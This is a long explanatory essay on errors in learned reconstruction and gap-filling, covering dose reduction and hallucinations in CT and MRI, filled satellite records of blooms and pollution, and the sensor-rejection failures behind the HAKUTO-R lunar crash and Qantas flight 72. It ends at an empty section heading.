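Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, cut the dose by 65 percent in 51 patients. Radiologists rated the reduced-dose images reconstructed by deep learning above the standard-dose images reconstructed conventionally. But in the reduced-dose images they found only 47 of the 65 lesions up to 5 mm, compared with 63 at the standard dose. The 16 lost lesions were a quarter of the smallest ones but only a tenth of all 161, so a single overall detection rate would have made the loss look minor. The reduced dose was 12.2 mGy, not far below the standard dose that Njølstad and colleagues used, so a percentage reduction means little without the starting dose.

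Smaller dose reductions have sometimes done no measurable harm. In one trial, 154 patients each had a full-dose scan and a second scan at a dose 30, 50 or 70 percent lower. With learned reconstruction, detection of liver metastases was "non-inferior" at the 30 and 50 percent reductions, meaning that any loss was smaller than a margin set in advance. At the 70 percent reduction, the radiologists did worse on metastases under 1 cm. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing with Dual-Energy CT Detection* reports a prospective study that supports a reduction of up to 45 percent. But its lower-dose scans also used dual-energy CT, which records X-rays at two energies, so some of the benefit may come from the different data rather than the network.

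The trials disagree about whether halving the dose loses lesions. The absolute doses were similar, at 6.8 mGy in the trial that found no loss and 7.8 mGy in the one by Njølstad and colleagues, which did find a loss. Differences in the lesions, the scoring or the timing of the contrast agent might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown which. The results for larger cuts are more consistent, since all three trials that reduced the dose by about two-thirds lost small lesions.

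Learned reconstruction can also help radiologists find more lesions. In *Low-dose liver CT*, Caruso, De Santis and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the same scans of 50 patients with a learned method and an iterative one. Radiologists found 32 of 33 lesions up to 5 mm on the learned images and 26 on the iterative ones. Kanan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 121 patients. The more experienced of their two readers counted 733 metastases on the high-strength learned images and 686 on the iterative ones, while the other reader's counts did not differ significantly. The team checked the extra findings only where both readers agreed on them. In ten patients, other scans confirmed a total of 14 metastases, with a median size of 7 mm, that the readers had missed on the iterative images. In one patient, both readers missed an 11 mm metastasis on the learned image that they had seen on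 the iterative one.

These gains don't contradict the losses, because the studies made different comparisons. In the studies by Caruso and colleagues and by Kanan and colleagues, both methods used the same raw data. A better reconstruction can make visible a lesion that is present in the data but hard for a person to see through the noise. The dose trials compared a learned reconstruction of less data with a conventional reconstruction of more data, so the network had to compensate for photons that the scanner never recorded.

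A gain on the same data is therefore a reason to use learned reconstruction at the current dose, but not a reason to lower the dose. Even that gain is uncertain, because Njølstad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods at the same dose. This may be because their strength setting or readers differed from those of Caruso and colleagues.

### Errors that look like anatomy

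Radiologists can usually recognise conventional image errors. If a scanner covers too few angles, for example, lines appear across the image that don't resemble any organ. Granstedt and colleagues contrast these with the errors in a CT image that a network had enlarged from a low-resolution version. The image looked like an ordinary scan but contained false loops of bowel and false plaque-like spots. These errors became obvious only next to an image made from the complete data.

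This is why their definition of a hallucination requires the error to be plausible as well as wrong. They call a hallucination "impactful" if it makes the device perform worse at its task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. The label depends on how people use the image. A false spot that is irrelevant to the current question can become impactful if another doctor later consults the same scan. Plausibility also depends on the user, since a patient may believe an error that is obvious to a specialist.

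Plausible errors are more dangerous than obvious ones because radiologists are less likely to catch them. Suppose a conventional method makes 10 serious errors in a thousand scans and radiologists catch 9 of them, while a learned method makes 4 and they catch 1. The learned method makes fewer errors, but three of its errors affect patients, compared with one from the conventional method. Granstedt and colleagues warn that this could happen but do not estimate how often it does.

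Image reconstructions have both invented findings and lost real ones. Granstedt and colleagues cite a 2024 clinical report in which a learned reconstruction of a fast MRI scan added a false delamination, or separation, of the cartilage in a joint. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces two more cases from earlier work. One reconstruction added a groove to the surface of a brain, and the other removed the evidence of a torn meniscus from a knee. Removing the evidence of the tear resembles the imputation bias that makes a fault in a plant look normal.

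### Hallucination maps

To find errors of this kind, developers need to know which parts of an image came from the measurements and which came from the prior. Bhadra and colleagues separate them with hallucination maps, which build on the null space, the set of differences that the scanner can't detect. Let $\theta$ be the true image, $\hat\theta$ the reconstruction, $g$ the raw data and $H$ the matrix that describes how the scanner turns an image into data. The pseudoinverse $H^+$ turns data back into an image without adding anything in the null space. The procedure has four steps:

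1. Compute $H^+g$, the image that contains only what the measurements determine.
2. Compute $H^+H\hat\theta$, the part of the reconstruction that the scanner could have measured, and subtract the image from step 1. The result is the measurement-space map, which shows where the reconstruction conflicts with the data.
3. Take the parts of the reconstruction and the true image that the scanner could not have measured, and subtract one from the other: $(I - H^+H)(\hat\theta - \theta)$. The result is the null-space map, which shows what the prior got wrong.
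4. Process the null-space map to pick out errors that matter for the task. In their example, Bhadra and colleagues smoothed it, kept the brightest 5 percent and discarded regions smaller than 100 pixels.

The two-tank example from earlier shows what the maps can detect. The sensor reads a total of 10, so step 1 gives (5, 5). Suppose each tank holds 5, but the retrained model reports 9 and 1. Step 2 gives (5, 5) − (5, 5) = (0, 0) because the reported amounts also add up to 10. Step 3 gives (4, −4) − (0, 0) = (4, −4), which is the difference the model invented.

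The definition also sets the null-space map to zero wherever the reconstruction itself adds nothing in the null space. If the tanks hold 9 and 1 and the model reports 5 and 5, both maps are blank, although an alarm would miss the full tank. This is consistent with the purpose of the maps, because the model has invented nothing. In an image from a neural network, hardly any pixel has a null-space part of exactly zero, so omissions normally show up too, but a blank map alone does not rule out a lost finding.

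Step 3 also requires the true image, so the null-space map can be drawn only in laboratory tests. A hospital could in principle draw the measurement-space map for any patient, but that map can't show errors in the null space. Some reconstruction methods force the image to agree with the data, which removes errors from the measurement-space map but doesn't change the null-space map.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on a network trained with 2,500 brain images of adults, in a simulated MRI scan that recorded a third of the data. On scans of other adults, the network made smaller null-space errors than two methods that had not learned from any images. On scans of children with epilepsy, its errors were about as large as those of the other two methods, and false structures appeared. The children's scans also came from different machines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of age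 from that of the scanner. In the adult scans, one false structure appeared with all three methods. The null-space map didn't show it because it came from simulated measurement errors rather than a prior, but it could still mislead a radiologist.

The maps are hard to use with commercial scanners. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may not have access to the matrix $H$, and that the calculation can take too much memory. Their alternative needs only the learned image and a reference image made from complete data. It cuts both into small patches and measures how well each pair agrees at coarse, medium and fine levels of detail. It flags a patch if the pair stops agreeing at too coarse a level. Developers choose the cut-off using patches that experts or hallucination maps have already identified as false.

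They tested a network that enlarges CT images on 188 images of one new patient. The network had learned from images made with a smooth filter. On smooth-filter images of this patient, the program flagged 3.7 percent of patches as possible hallucinations. On sharp-filter images of the same patient, it flagged 6.5 percent, about three-quarters more. A flagged patch is only a candidate for an expert to check, and the program missed some hallucinations that it caught in neighbouring slices.

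### Small changes that produce false structures

Researchers have also looked for hallucinations by making tiny changes to the raw data. In 2020, Antun and colleagues tested several networks this way, as well as with small structural changes, such as an added tumour, and with different numbers of samples. The University of Cambridge announced that AI was "highly unstable" in medical image reconstruction and that conventional methods typically did not have these problems.

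Later work weakened that contrast. Buğday and colleagues recount that Genzel and colleagues found networks resilient to such changes, while Darestani and colleagues found that conventional methods were also vulnerable to changes designed for them. Gottschling and colleagues, who include three of the 2020 researchers, then proved that any method becomes unstable if it is too accurate on details that the scanner barely measures, though they add that conventional methods arguably suffer less dramatically.

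Stability does not prevent hallucinations either. The model that always reports 9 and 1 for a total of 10 could be stable, in that a small change in the total would change its report only slightly, and still be wrong on every ordinary day.

Buğday and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans, and two widely studied networks. For each scan, a program searched for a small change $\delta$ to the raw data $z$ that would make the network $F$ draw a short white line in the middle of the image. With $y_t$ as the image containing the line and $m$ as a mask that equals 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere, it minimised

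$$\frac{\lVert m \odot (F(z+\delta) - y_t)\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert_1} + \frac{\lVert (1-m) \odot (F(z+\delta) - F(z))\rVert^2}{\lVert 1-m\rVert_1}$$

The first term is small when the line appears, and the second is small when the rest of the image stays the same. The program could change each value in the raw data by at most one millionth, in the data's own units.

A basic reconstruction without a network gave almost the same image from the original and altered data, with an average error of 1 or 2 percent. The networks' images differed by 10 to 76 percent on average, depending on the network and the type of scan. The damage often spread beyond the line. In some images, brains gained false grooves or knee joints changed shape.

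The team then checked whether a hospital could detect the altered scans by comparing each network image with a conventional reconstruction. They used three common quality scores, two based on pixel differences and one on structural similarity. The scores for the original and altered scans overlapped almost completely, so no cut-off could reliably separate the two.

A small false feature has little effect on an average over the whole image. Suppose an image has 320 × 320 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a network and a conventional method normally differ by about 0.05 at each pixel. The mean squared difference is then about 0.0025. A false line of 50 pixels, each wrong by 0.5, adds only $50 \times 0.25 / 102{,}400$, or about 0.00012. Ordinary variation between patients could easily hide this 5 percent rise.

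The experiment shows that these networks can produce false structures from nearly unchanged data, but not how often they do so in practice. A program designed every change to cause an error, whereas scanner noise is random. Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, which goes beyond their evidence because they did not test random noise of the same size. They also cite the proof by Gottschling and colleagues that hallucinations are "not rare events", but explain that this means a probability above zero, which could still be very small.

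### Checks before and during clinical use

Since quality scores miss both lost lesions and false structures, a hospital should have radiologists test the images on the diagnostic task they will perform with them. The radiologists should read learned and conventional images of the same patients in random order, without knowing which is which. The hospital should use other scans or later follow-up to determine which findings were real. If it plans to lower the dose, the learned images in the test must come from scans at the lower dose. The result applies only to the tested combination of scanner, software setting, dose and type of lesion.

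The test should count false marks as well as misses. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for metastases on images from two learned methods. The share they found did not differ significantly between the methods, but they made 244 false marks with one and 332 with the other. Counting only the metastases found would have missed the difference in false marks per case, which was statistically significant for only one reader.

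Small lesions and rare lesions each need separate results, and the rare ones may be missing from even a large training set. The hospital may have to collect rare cases deliberately, because a random sample of patients would contain too few. A good score on a few lesions is weak evidence. In the study by Caruso and colleagues, readers found 32 of 33 small lesions, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84 percent.

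Kc and colleagues fairly object to relying on reader studies alone, because these studies measure performance on one chosen task and hallucinations are unpredictable. A test on liver metastases, for example, might not reveal a false plaque in an artery. Comparing patches of the reconstructed image with images from complete data can find errors that nobody thought to look for, but it can't show whether those errors would change a diagnosis, so the two tests complement each other.

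During clinical use, radiologists should be able to open a conventional reconstruction of the same scan. This requires no extra radiation, but the hospital has to keep the raw data or save both versions. Kanan and colleagues had to exclude patients for whom one of these was missing. If a finding appears in only one version, the radiologist should treat it as unresolved. The 14 extra metastases in their study were real, and so was the one that readers missed on the learned image. Agreement between the versions gives limited reassurance, because both use the same raw data. At the lowest dose in the trial by Njølstad and colleagues, readers missed more than half of the small lesions with either method.

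When a decision such as surgery depends on a single feature, a repeat scan can provide a reference measurement. The second scan should collect more data or use a different technique. Repeating the same fast scan with the same network would probably not reproduce a false feature caused by random noise, but it could easily reproduce one caused by the network's prior. A slower MRI scan with complete data would avoid repeating the network's error, and an MRI can check a doubtful CT finding without any more X-rays.

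A repeat scan offers little protection against lost findings, because a radiologist who sees nothing has no reason to order one. The main protection is to base the dose on the smallest lesion that would change the patient's treatment. Njølstad and colleagues suggest that lower doses may suit the follow-up of stable disease, where finding larger lesions is enough. For a patient whose surgeon needs to know about every small metastasis, their results support using the standard dose.

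## Checking gap-filled satellite records

Public agencies use satellites to watch for algal blooms, air pollution and storms, but the records have many gaps, some of them unavoidable because clouds block the view. Software often fills these gaps with estimates, so a map may show clean water in a place that no satellite has observed for a week.

### Why the gaps occur at bad times

Cloud, the main cause of gaps, hides more than 55 percent of the Earth's surface, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues in *Attention-Driven and Multi-Scale Feature Integrated Approach for Earth Surface Temperature Data Reconstruction*. Microwave instruments can measure through most clouds that aren't producing rain, but some leave gaps between the strips they scan on successive orbits. Instruments that need reflected sunlight record nothing during the polar night. Instruments also break down, and sometimes a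 mission ends before its successor is in orbit.

Many gaps in satellite records occur when the danger is greatest. Lake Taihu, in eastern China, had an algal bloom in 2007 that caused a drinking-water crisis. *Evaluation of Gap-Filling Methods for Inland Water Color Remote Sensing Data* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the lake's data from the satellite instrument MODIS was missing between 2003 and 2023, with no valid observation on an average of 227 days a year. June had the most missing data, at 77 percent, and it falls in the middle of the season when preventing blooms matters most.

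The Po Valley in northern Italy has a similar problem in winter, when layers of warm air trap pollution near the ground. In *Improving Sentinel-5P Imagery Usability Through Machine Learning Gap-Filling*, Wu, Yordanov and Brovelli found that the share of missing nitrogen dioxide data rose from 36 percent in summer to 53 percent in winter. For sulfur dioxide it reached 93 percent, partly because the quality filter rejects data taken when the sun is low.

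### How software fills the gaps

The simplest methods fill gaps using values nearby in time or space. Linear interpolation over time draws a straight line across a gap, so it misses a bloom that grew and faded during it. Kriging estimates a missing pixel by averaging the surrounding ones, giving more weight to those at distances where values usually agree.

DINEOF, a widely used statistical method, looks for patterns across the whole record. Mehdipour, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of gap-filling techniques applied to satellite phytoplankton composition products*, describe the procedure:

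1. Put the record in a table with a row for each day and a column for each pixel, subtract the average, and enter zero in every gap.
2. Find the pattern that explains the most variation in the table.
3. Replace the gaps with the values that this pattern predicts, and repeat step 2 until they stop changing.
4. Add more patterns one at a time, and stop when the error on some deliberately hidden pixels keeps rising.

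With $p$ patterns, the filled value for day $i$ and pixel $j$, relative to the average, is

$$\hat{x}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_{ik}\, b_{jk}$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ on that day and $b_{jk}$ is its size at that pixel. Suppose a lake has one pattern, in which the south departs from its average by twice as much as the north. If cloud covers the south and the north is 5 units above average, DINEOF fills the south with 10 above average. But if a bloom starts only in the south, the north stays at its average and so does the filled value.

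DINCAE, a neural network for the same task, takes images from several consecutive days and produces a complete one. For each pixel it gives an estimate $\hat{y}$ and an expected error $\hat\sigma$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum\left[\left(\frac{y-\hat{y}}{\hat\sigma}\right)^2 + \log \hat\sigma^2\right]$$

over the $N$ pixels with a measured value $y$. The first term is large when the actual error exceeds the expected one, and the second discourages needlessly large expected errors. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that $\hat\sigma$ leaves out the satellite's own measurement error.

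Some networks also use other data. Wu and colleagues included weather, elevation, land cover, population and the previous day's pollution from an atmospheric model in theirs. These inputs are available under cloud and help the network respond to wind or rain, but an accidental release from a factory might not change any of them that day.

### How the usual test can flatter a method

The satellite has no readings from under the cloud, so researchers usually test a method by hiding clear pixels and checking its estimates against the real readings. The score depends heavily on which pixels they hide. If they hide 10 percent at random, a hidden pixel still has about seven of its eight neighbours, and averaging those may be enough to get a good score, even though a pixel in the middle of a large cloud has no measured neighbours to average.

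Wu and colleagues tested the same network both ways on data from 2023. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance explained. A score of zero means the network predicts no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it predicts worse.

| Hidden pixels | Nitrogen dioxide | Sulfur dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0.947 | 0.739 |
| Blocks of 32 × 32 | 0.097 | 0.050 |
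| Blocks of 32 × 32, March only | 0.126 | −0.102 |

On the blocks, the network's typical error for nitrogen dioxide was 95 percent of the standard deviation, so it had almost no skill. The paper's abstract gives only the random-pixel scores. Its conclusion compares the network's random-pixel score of 0.95 for nitrogen dioxide with about 0.09 for a simpler model, but the simpler model's test, like the block test, had removed the information from neighbouring pixels. It is fairer to compare the simpler model's score with the network's block score of 0.097, which is almost the same.

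Other researchers use test gaps with more realistic shapes. Mehdipour and colleagues copied the outlines of clouds from cloudy days onto other days. *AODDiff* (2025), which fills gaps in records of smoke, dust and other airborne particles, takes its test gaps from weather data on cloud cover, because random pixels and simple blocks can't reproduce the shape and persistence of real gaps.

Test gaps shaped like real clouds still don't reproduce the conditions under clouds. The hidden pixels come from places where the sky was clear, so a storm-shaped gap may cover calm water. If storms wash nutrients into a lake and set off blooms, the test will contain too few of those blooms. Quality filters for ocean-colour data also discard pixels with thick aerosols, so the worst smoke never enters the test.

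Storms are also hard to reconstruct when whole images are missing. In *Impute-Net*, Pahlevi, Ghobakhlou and Whalley (2025) removed between one and six consecutive images, taken ten minutes apart, from a month of weather-satellite data. Errors were largest in intense cloud and at cloud edges. For the longer gaps, a network that blurred the clouds had a slightly lower average error than one that kept their structure, so a forecaster who chose by average error would pick the network that blurs storms. The sharper network also uses images from after the gap, which a live warning system would not have.

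### What the bloom studies tested

Liu, Johnson and Chandra (2026), in *Remote sensing data imputation using deep learning for multispectral imagery*, compared six neural networks with linear interpolation on four Australian lakes. Their images came from PlanetScope SuperDove satellites, which record eight bands of light at a resolution of about 3 metres. The interpolation and three of the networks worked on single images, while the other three networks used sequences of five. The researchers chose images with little cloud and hid 10 percent of the pixels under artificial clouds.

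The best networks raised the correlation with the hidden values by 0.13 to 0.17 and cut the typical error in reflectance by 0.006 to 0.019. A plain convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, did best on three lakes. On the fourth, Lake Burragorang, interpolation had a median error of 0.038. The best network had an error of 0.027, but another that the researchers ranked among the top two had an error of 0.048. Networks that used sequences generally did worse than those that didn't, probably because the images were often several days apart.

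Liu and colleagues tested bloom detection only indirectly. They calculated an index of algae from the red and near-red bands, averaged it over the whole lake and classed each day as low, moderate to high, or at risk of a bloom (an index above 0.1). At Lake Carramar, both the network and interpolation gave the same shares of days in each class as the original images. This is weak evidence that either method fills gaps accurately, because about 90 percent of the pixels in each average were measured. If the network understated the index by 0.05 in every hidden pixel, the lake average would fall by only 0.005. In the example images of Carramar, the network tended to underestimate the index under the artificial clouds.

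The difference between the methods was clearer at Lake Hume, where the network's lake averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones, compared with 0.71 for interpolation. But there were few bloom days to detect. The published shares for the three classes add up to 130 percent, so the 33.8 percent given for bloom risk is almost certainly a misprint. The other two classes leave 3.4 percent for bloom risk, or about eight of the 225 days. Matching shares also don't show that the network identified the right days. The researchers acknowledge that their training data may contain too few peak blooms and that they did not test fully clouded images.

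The Lake Taihu study tested the methods with and without a bloom, under light, medium and heavy artificial cloud. Without a bloom, DINEOF and DINCAE did well even under heavy cloud, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81. During a bloom, both underestimated chlorophyll at many points under heavy cloud and did not accurately show where the bloom was. They still did better than the older methods. The correlation for Savitzky–Golay filtering, which fits a smooth curve through each pixel's recent values, fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

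The researchers also compared the filled values with water samples. DINEOF's typical error was 14.4 micrograms per litre, compared with 8.4 on pixels hidden under heavy cloud without a bloom. Some of the difference comes from the satellite, whose own chlorophyll values differ from water samples by about 7.5. If the two errors were independent, they would combine to

$$\sqrt{8.4^2 + 7.5^2} \approx 11.3$$

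which is still below 14.4, so real gaps were probably harder to fill than the artificial ones. Even so, DINEOF's correlation with the samples was 0.77, which is useful for following the lake's general condition on days with no other data. It is weaker support for a bloom alarm. On 20 January 2020, another satellite saw a bloom in the south-west of the lake that the filled MODIS images did not show. This may not have been a miss, because the other satellite usually passed in the morning and MODIS in the afternoon.

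Comparison with water samples can change which method looks best. Mehdipour and colleagues filled gaps in three years of Atlantic data on total chlorophyll and on five groups of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae and bacteria at the base of the marine food web. On hidden pixels, DINEOF's error was 66 percent higher than DINCAE's for total chlorophyll and 16 percent higher for the groups. But against samples that a research ship collected in May and June 2018, DINEOF did better on the groups, with an $R^2$ 27 to 117 percent higher. A likely reason is that the hidden values are themselves satellite estimates with large errors, and DINCAE reproduced both the values and their errors more closely. Samples from a single voyage can't show which method is better in general.

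The same samples show why average accuracy is not enough. For total chlorophyll, the median error was about 35 percent before and after gap-filling, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose from 0.25 to 0.52 milligrams per cubic metre. Much of this rise occurred because the filled pixels were in water with more chlorophyll. Relative to the average concentration, the error rose by only 17 percent, but the reliability of an alarm with a fixed chlorophyll limit depends on the absolute error. The two methods also produced visibly different blooms of diatoms, one of the phytoplankton groups, from the same data for 26 May 2018, so at least one must have been wrong.

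### The year without GRACE

The two GRACE satellites measured changes in the water stored on land through its effect on gravity. One satellite followed the other, and changes in the mass below altered the distance between them. The mission ended in 2017, and its successor, GRACE-FO, did not launch until May 2018. *Reconstructing GRACE Terrestrial Water Storage with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Eicker, 2026) describes the two missions as the only source of direct, globally consistent observations of these changes, so researchers had to fill the gap with estimates.

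One way to fill a gap is to continue the record's own patterns. *CIDR interpolation* (2025) does this with singular spectrum analysis, which separates a record into components such as a trend and repeating cycles. This works well for a regular wet season, but a short drought that began and ended inside the gap would not appear in the filled data.

Eicker's network instead learns how GRACE readings relate to rainfall, evaporation and runoff, and uses this to extend the record back to 1940. Such a network could respond to a drought during a gap. It would have more trouble detecting groundwater pumping by farmers, which lowers stored water but may barely change those inputs. In South America, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with GRACE for averages over river basins but only 0.69 for individual grid cells. These correlations correspond to about 88 and 48 percent of the variance, so a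 good result for a basin is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for a single aquifer.

Wells provide a check that doesn't depend on the satellites. *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry* (2026) compares its estimates with a large collection of well records and finds that its trends have smaller errors than those of two existing alternatives. Wells measure water level directly, but converting that to stored water requires an estimate of specific yield, the amount of water that a given change in level represents. Specific yield was the largest source of uncertainty.

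If users know in advance that a mission will end, they can run the replacement alongside the instrument and compare the two. US hurricane forecasters nearly lost that chance in 2025. On 25 June, the weather agency NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) announced that data from a group of military satellites would stop by 30 June, including microwave readings that forecasters use to examine storms. After a one-month delay to the cutoff, the military agreed to keep supplying the data. NASA's *Status Update on DMSP Data Products* (2025) gives the new end date as September 2026 and explains that the extension gives teams time to adapt their methods.

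### Invented detail in sharpened images

A satellite image with no missing pixels can still lack the detail a user needs. Super-resolution software sharpens the image by dividing each pixel into smaller ones. Going from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels replaces each measured value with 16 estimated ones. As with the two tanks that share a sensor, the measurement determines only the average of the 16 values, and the differences among them must come from other pixels or from the prior.

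Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turn this ambiguity into a test that needs no true high-resolution image of the place. Their algorithms look for realistic scenes that could all have produced the same measurement, allowing for noise, and estimate the largest difference between any two. If scenes $a$ and $b$ differ by $D$, then for any sharpened image $z$

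$$\lVert z-a\rVert + \lVert z-b\rVert \ge \lVert a-b\rVert = D$$

so $z$ must be wrong by at least $D/2$ for one of them. The researchers applied the method to images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, sharpened from 10 to 2.5 metres. The answer depends on which scenes count as realistic. If the collection has no flooded roads, the test can't show that a dry road and a flooded one would look the same.

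Researchers can measure invented detail directly by comparing a sharpened image with a real high-resolution one. *Beyond Pretty Pictures* (2025) did this for several methods of sharpening Sentinel-2 images. Among the methods that use learned models, one that sharpened a single image had the highest hallucination score, and one that combined several images had the lowest. This makes sense if the images are slightly offset from one another on the ground, because the extra images then add real measurements.

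Simple enlargement had an even lower hallucination score because it adds no fine detail, so a low score does not make an image useful. The score also poorly predicted how well a program could label the land in the image. A safety monitor therefore also needs the omission score, which counts real details missing from the sharpened image and predicted labeling performance much better.

### Checks before using a filled map

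As in a plant's removal test, some artificial gaps should be as long as the longest real ones, and some should cover known events, such as blooms, smoke or pollution peaks. The gaps should also be shaped like real clouds, and results for short and long gaps should be reported separately. If a lake is often under cloud for ten days, its managers learn very little from a test that hides one day at a time.

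A second instrument can sometimes see into the real gap. *RadarFill* (2026) fills the blind zones of a weather-radar network and compares the result with a different radar that covers part of them. It reports errors above set rain-echo intensities, along with the critical success index:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

If a filled lake map shows 60 of 100 real bloom pixels and adds 20 false ones, its critical success index (CSI) is 60/120, or 0.5. The index counts both misses and false alarms, so a method can't score well by blurring every bloom away or by showing blooms everywhere. Bloom studies could report the CSI for each gap length.

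Ground stations and water samples can provide reference measurements under cloud. Developers should hold back whole stations from training, because a model that has seen other days from a station may have learned only its usual level. They should also report results for filled pixels separately, because a combined figure would partly hide any difference in error. In the Atlantic study, the root-mean-square error for total chlorophyll was about 2.75 times as large on filled pixels as on measured ones. Sampling trips should include cloudy periods and the bloom season, even though clear days are more convenient.

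The final map should keep the original measurements and mark every filled pixel, for example with hatching. Keeping the originals may take an extra step, because DINEOF can smooth measured pixels too. In the Atlantic study, it typically changed measured total chlorophyll by about 25 percent. Any total computed from the map should also show which part is estimated. If cloud covers 60 square kilometres of a 100-square-kilometre lake and the visible part contains 15 square kilometres of bloom, a filled map might give a total of 20, but the satellite measurements show only that the total is between 15 and 75.

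## Deciding what happens when the estimate and the instrument disagree

The computer on an aircraft or spacecraft may have only a second or two to choose between an instrument's reading and an estimate that contradicts it, so engineers have to make that choice when they write the software. Someone who doubts a satellite map whose gaps were filled with estimates has more time and can wait for a clear day to check it.

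The software can use the reading, use the estimate, or stop relying on both and alert a person. It should use the reading if something real has changed and the estimate if the instrument has broken. Alerting a person avoids having to guess which has happened, but it works only if that person has time to act and the system can run without the value until then.

### HAKUTO-R and the crater rim

On 26 April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land an uncrewed spacecraft, HAKUTO-R, on the Moon. A laser rangefinder measured the lander's height above the ground. The onboard computer also estimated the height from an inertial measurement unit, which senses the lander's motion. SpaceNews reports that the two heights agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, its landing site.

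At the rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder's reading rose to match. ispace (2023) explains that the software rejected altitude readings too far from the estimate. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned for touchdown, and its estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. At that speed, the rest of the descent would have taken well over an hour. The lander ran out of fuel, fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres a second.

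The inertial estimate could not have shown the drop, because crossing a cliff changes the lander's height above the ground without changing its motion. The rim accounts for only 3 of the 5 km. Some of the rest may come from the errors that build up in inertial estimates when no measurement corrects them.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the filter's purpose was to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". It probably suited the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. Suppose a rangefinder falsely jumps by 3 km in one landing in 1,000, and the ground on a plain really drops that far in one landing in 100,000. A jump is then 100 times more likely to be a fault than a real drop, so rejecting the reading is sensible. On a route that crosses a 3 km cliff, the real drop happens on every landing. A jump is then about 1,000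 times more likely to be real than a fault, and rejecting the reading is disastrous.

The company moved the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, according to Ujiie to maximise the mission's benefit to ispace and its customers. The team ran many landing simulations, but ispace found that they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Simulations over flat ground can show that a filter rejects readings from a broken rangefinder, but not that it keeps using a working one when the ground drops. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

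The estimate also conflicted with the lander's motion. At an estimated altitude of zero, the lander should have been resting on the ground, but it was still descending with its engine on. A rule that discarded the estimate at that point would have restored the rangefinder's data. By then, however, the lander may not have had enough fuel to land from 5 km, in which case the rule would have needed to act sooner.

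### Qantas 72 and the remembered value

HAKUTO-R's software permanently rejected a working instrument. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the opposite error on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330. The software rejected a faulty instrument for just over a second, then accepted its data again without checking them.

The readings concerned the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's flight computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle. The aircraft had three units supplying this angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three to find faults:

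- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of the three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without first comparing it with unit 3 or limiting how fast it could change.

These rules handled a single spike, a steady drift and a sudden lasting error. They failed if a short spike started the 1.2-second period and another spike was present when it ended.

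On 7 October 2008, flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began sending false spikes in all its data. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received many warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later, two spikes in the unit's angle-of-attack data came 1.2 seconds apart. In the manufacturer's simulation, the true angle was 2.3° and the second spike was 50.6°, so the average was about 26°. The computers responded with a strong nose-down command. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

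The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened. The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

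Using the median could have prevented the error, since the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and a third value near 2.3° is close to 2.3°. Airbus used the median for most other flight data. It used an average here because of aerodynamic effects where the three sensors were mounted.

The 1.2-second rule followed a test flight in December 1991. Two sensors on one side of an A340, which shares the design, were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus then added the remembered value. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, so it required a fresh reading after that. The time limit was reasonable, but the software had no safe way to respond if the fresh reading was also bad.

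In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the design could handle them. Its engineers knew spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes that the unit marked as valid.

The ATSB found no other case like this accident in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. It found only three occasions on which this type of unit had produced such spikes, in over 128 million hours of use. One case in 28 million hours is within the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure, one per ten million hours, but far above Airbus's own target of one per billion. A single event can't establish the true rate, but it shows how easily a calculated probability can leave out a failure that nobody has thought of.

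Airbus removed the remembered value. The new software, which ATSB (2011) describes in a separate safety notice, still averages units 1 and 2, but it now also checks whether the three units agree and whether any one of them is oscillating. If a unit fails the oscillation check, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight and ignore any stall warnings based on that data.

### The Boeing 737-10's five monitors

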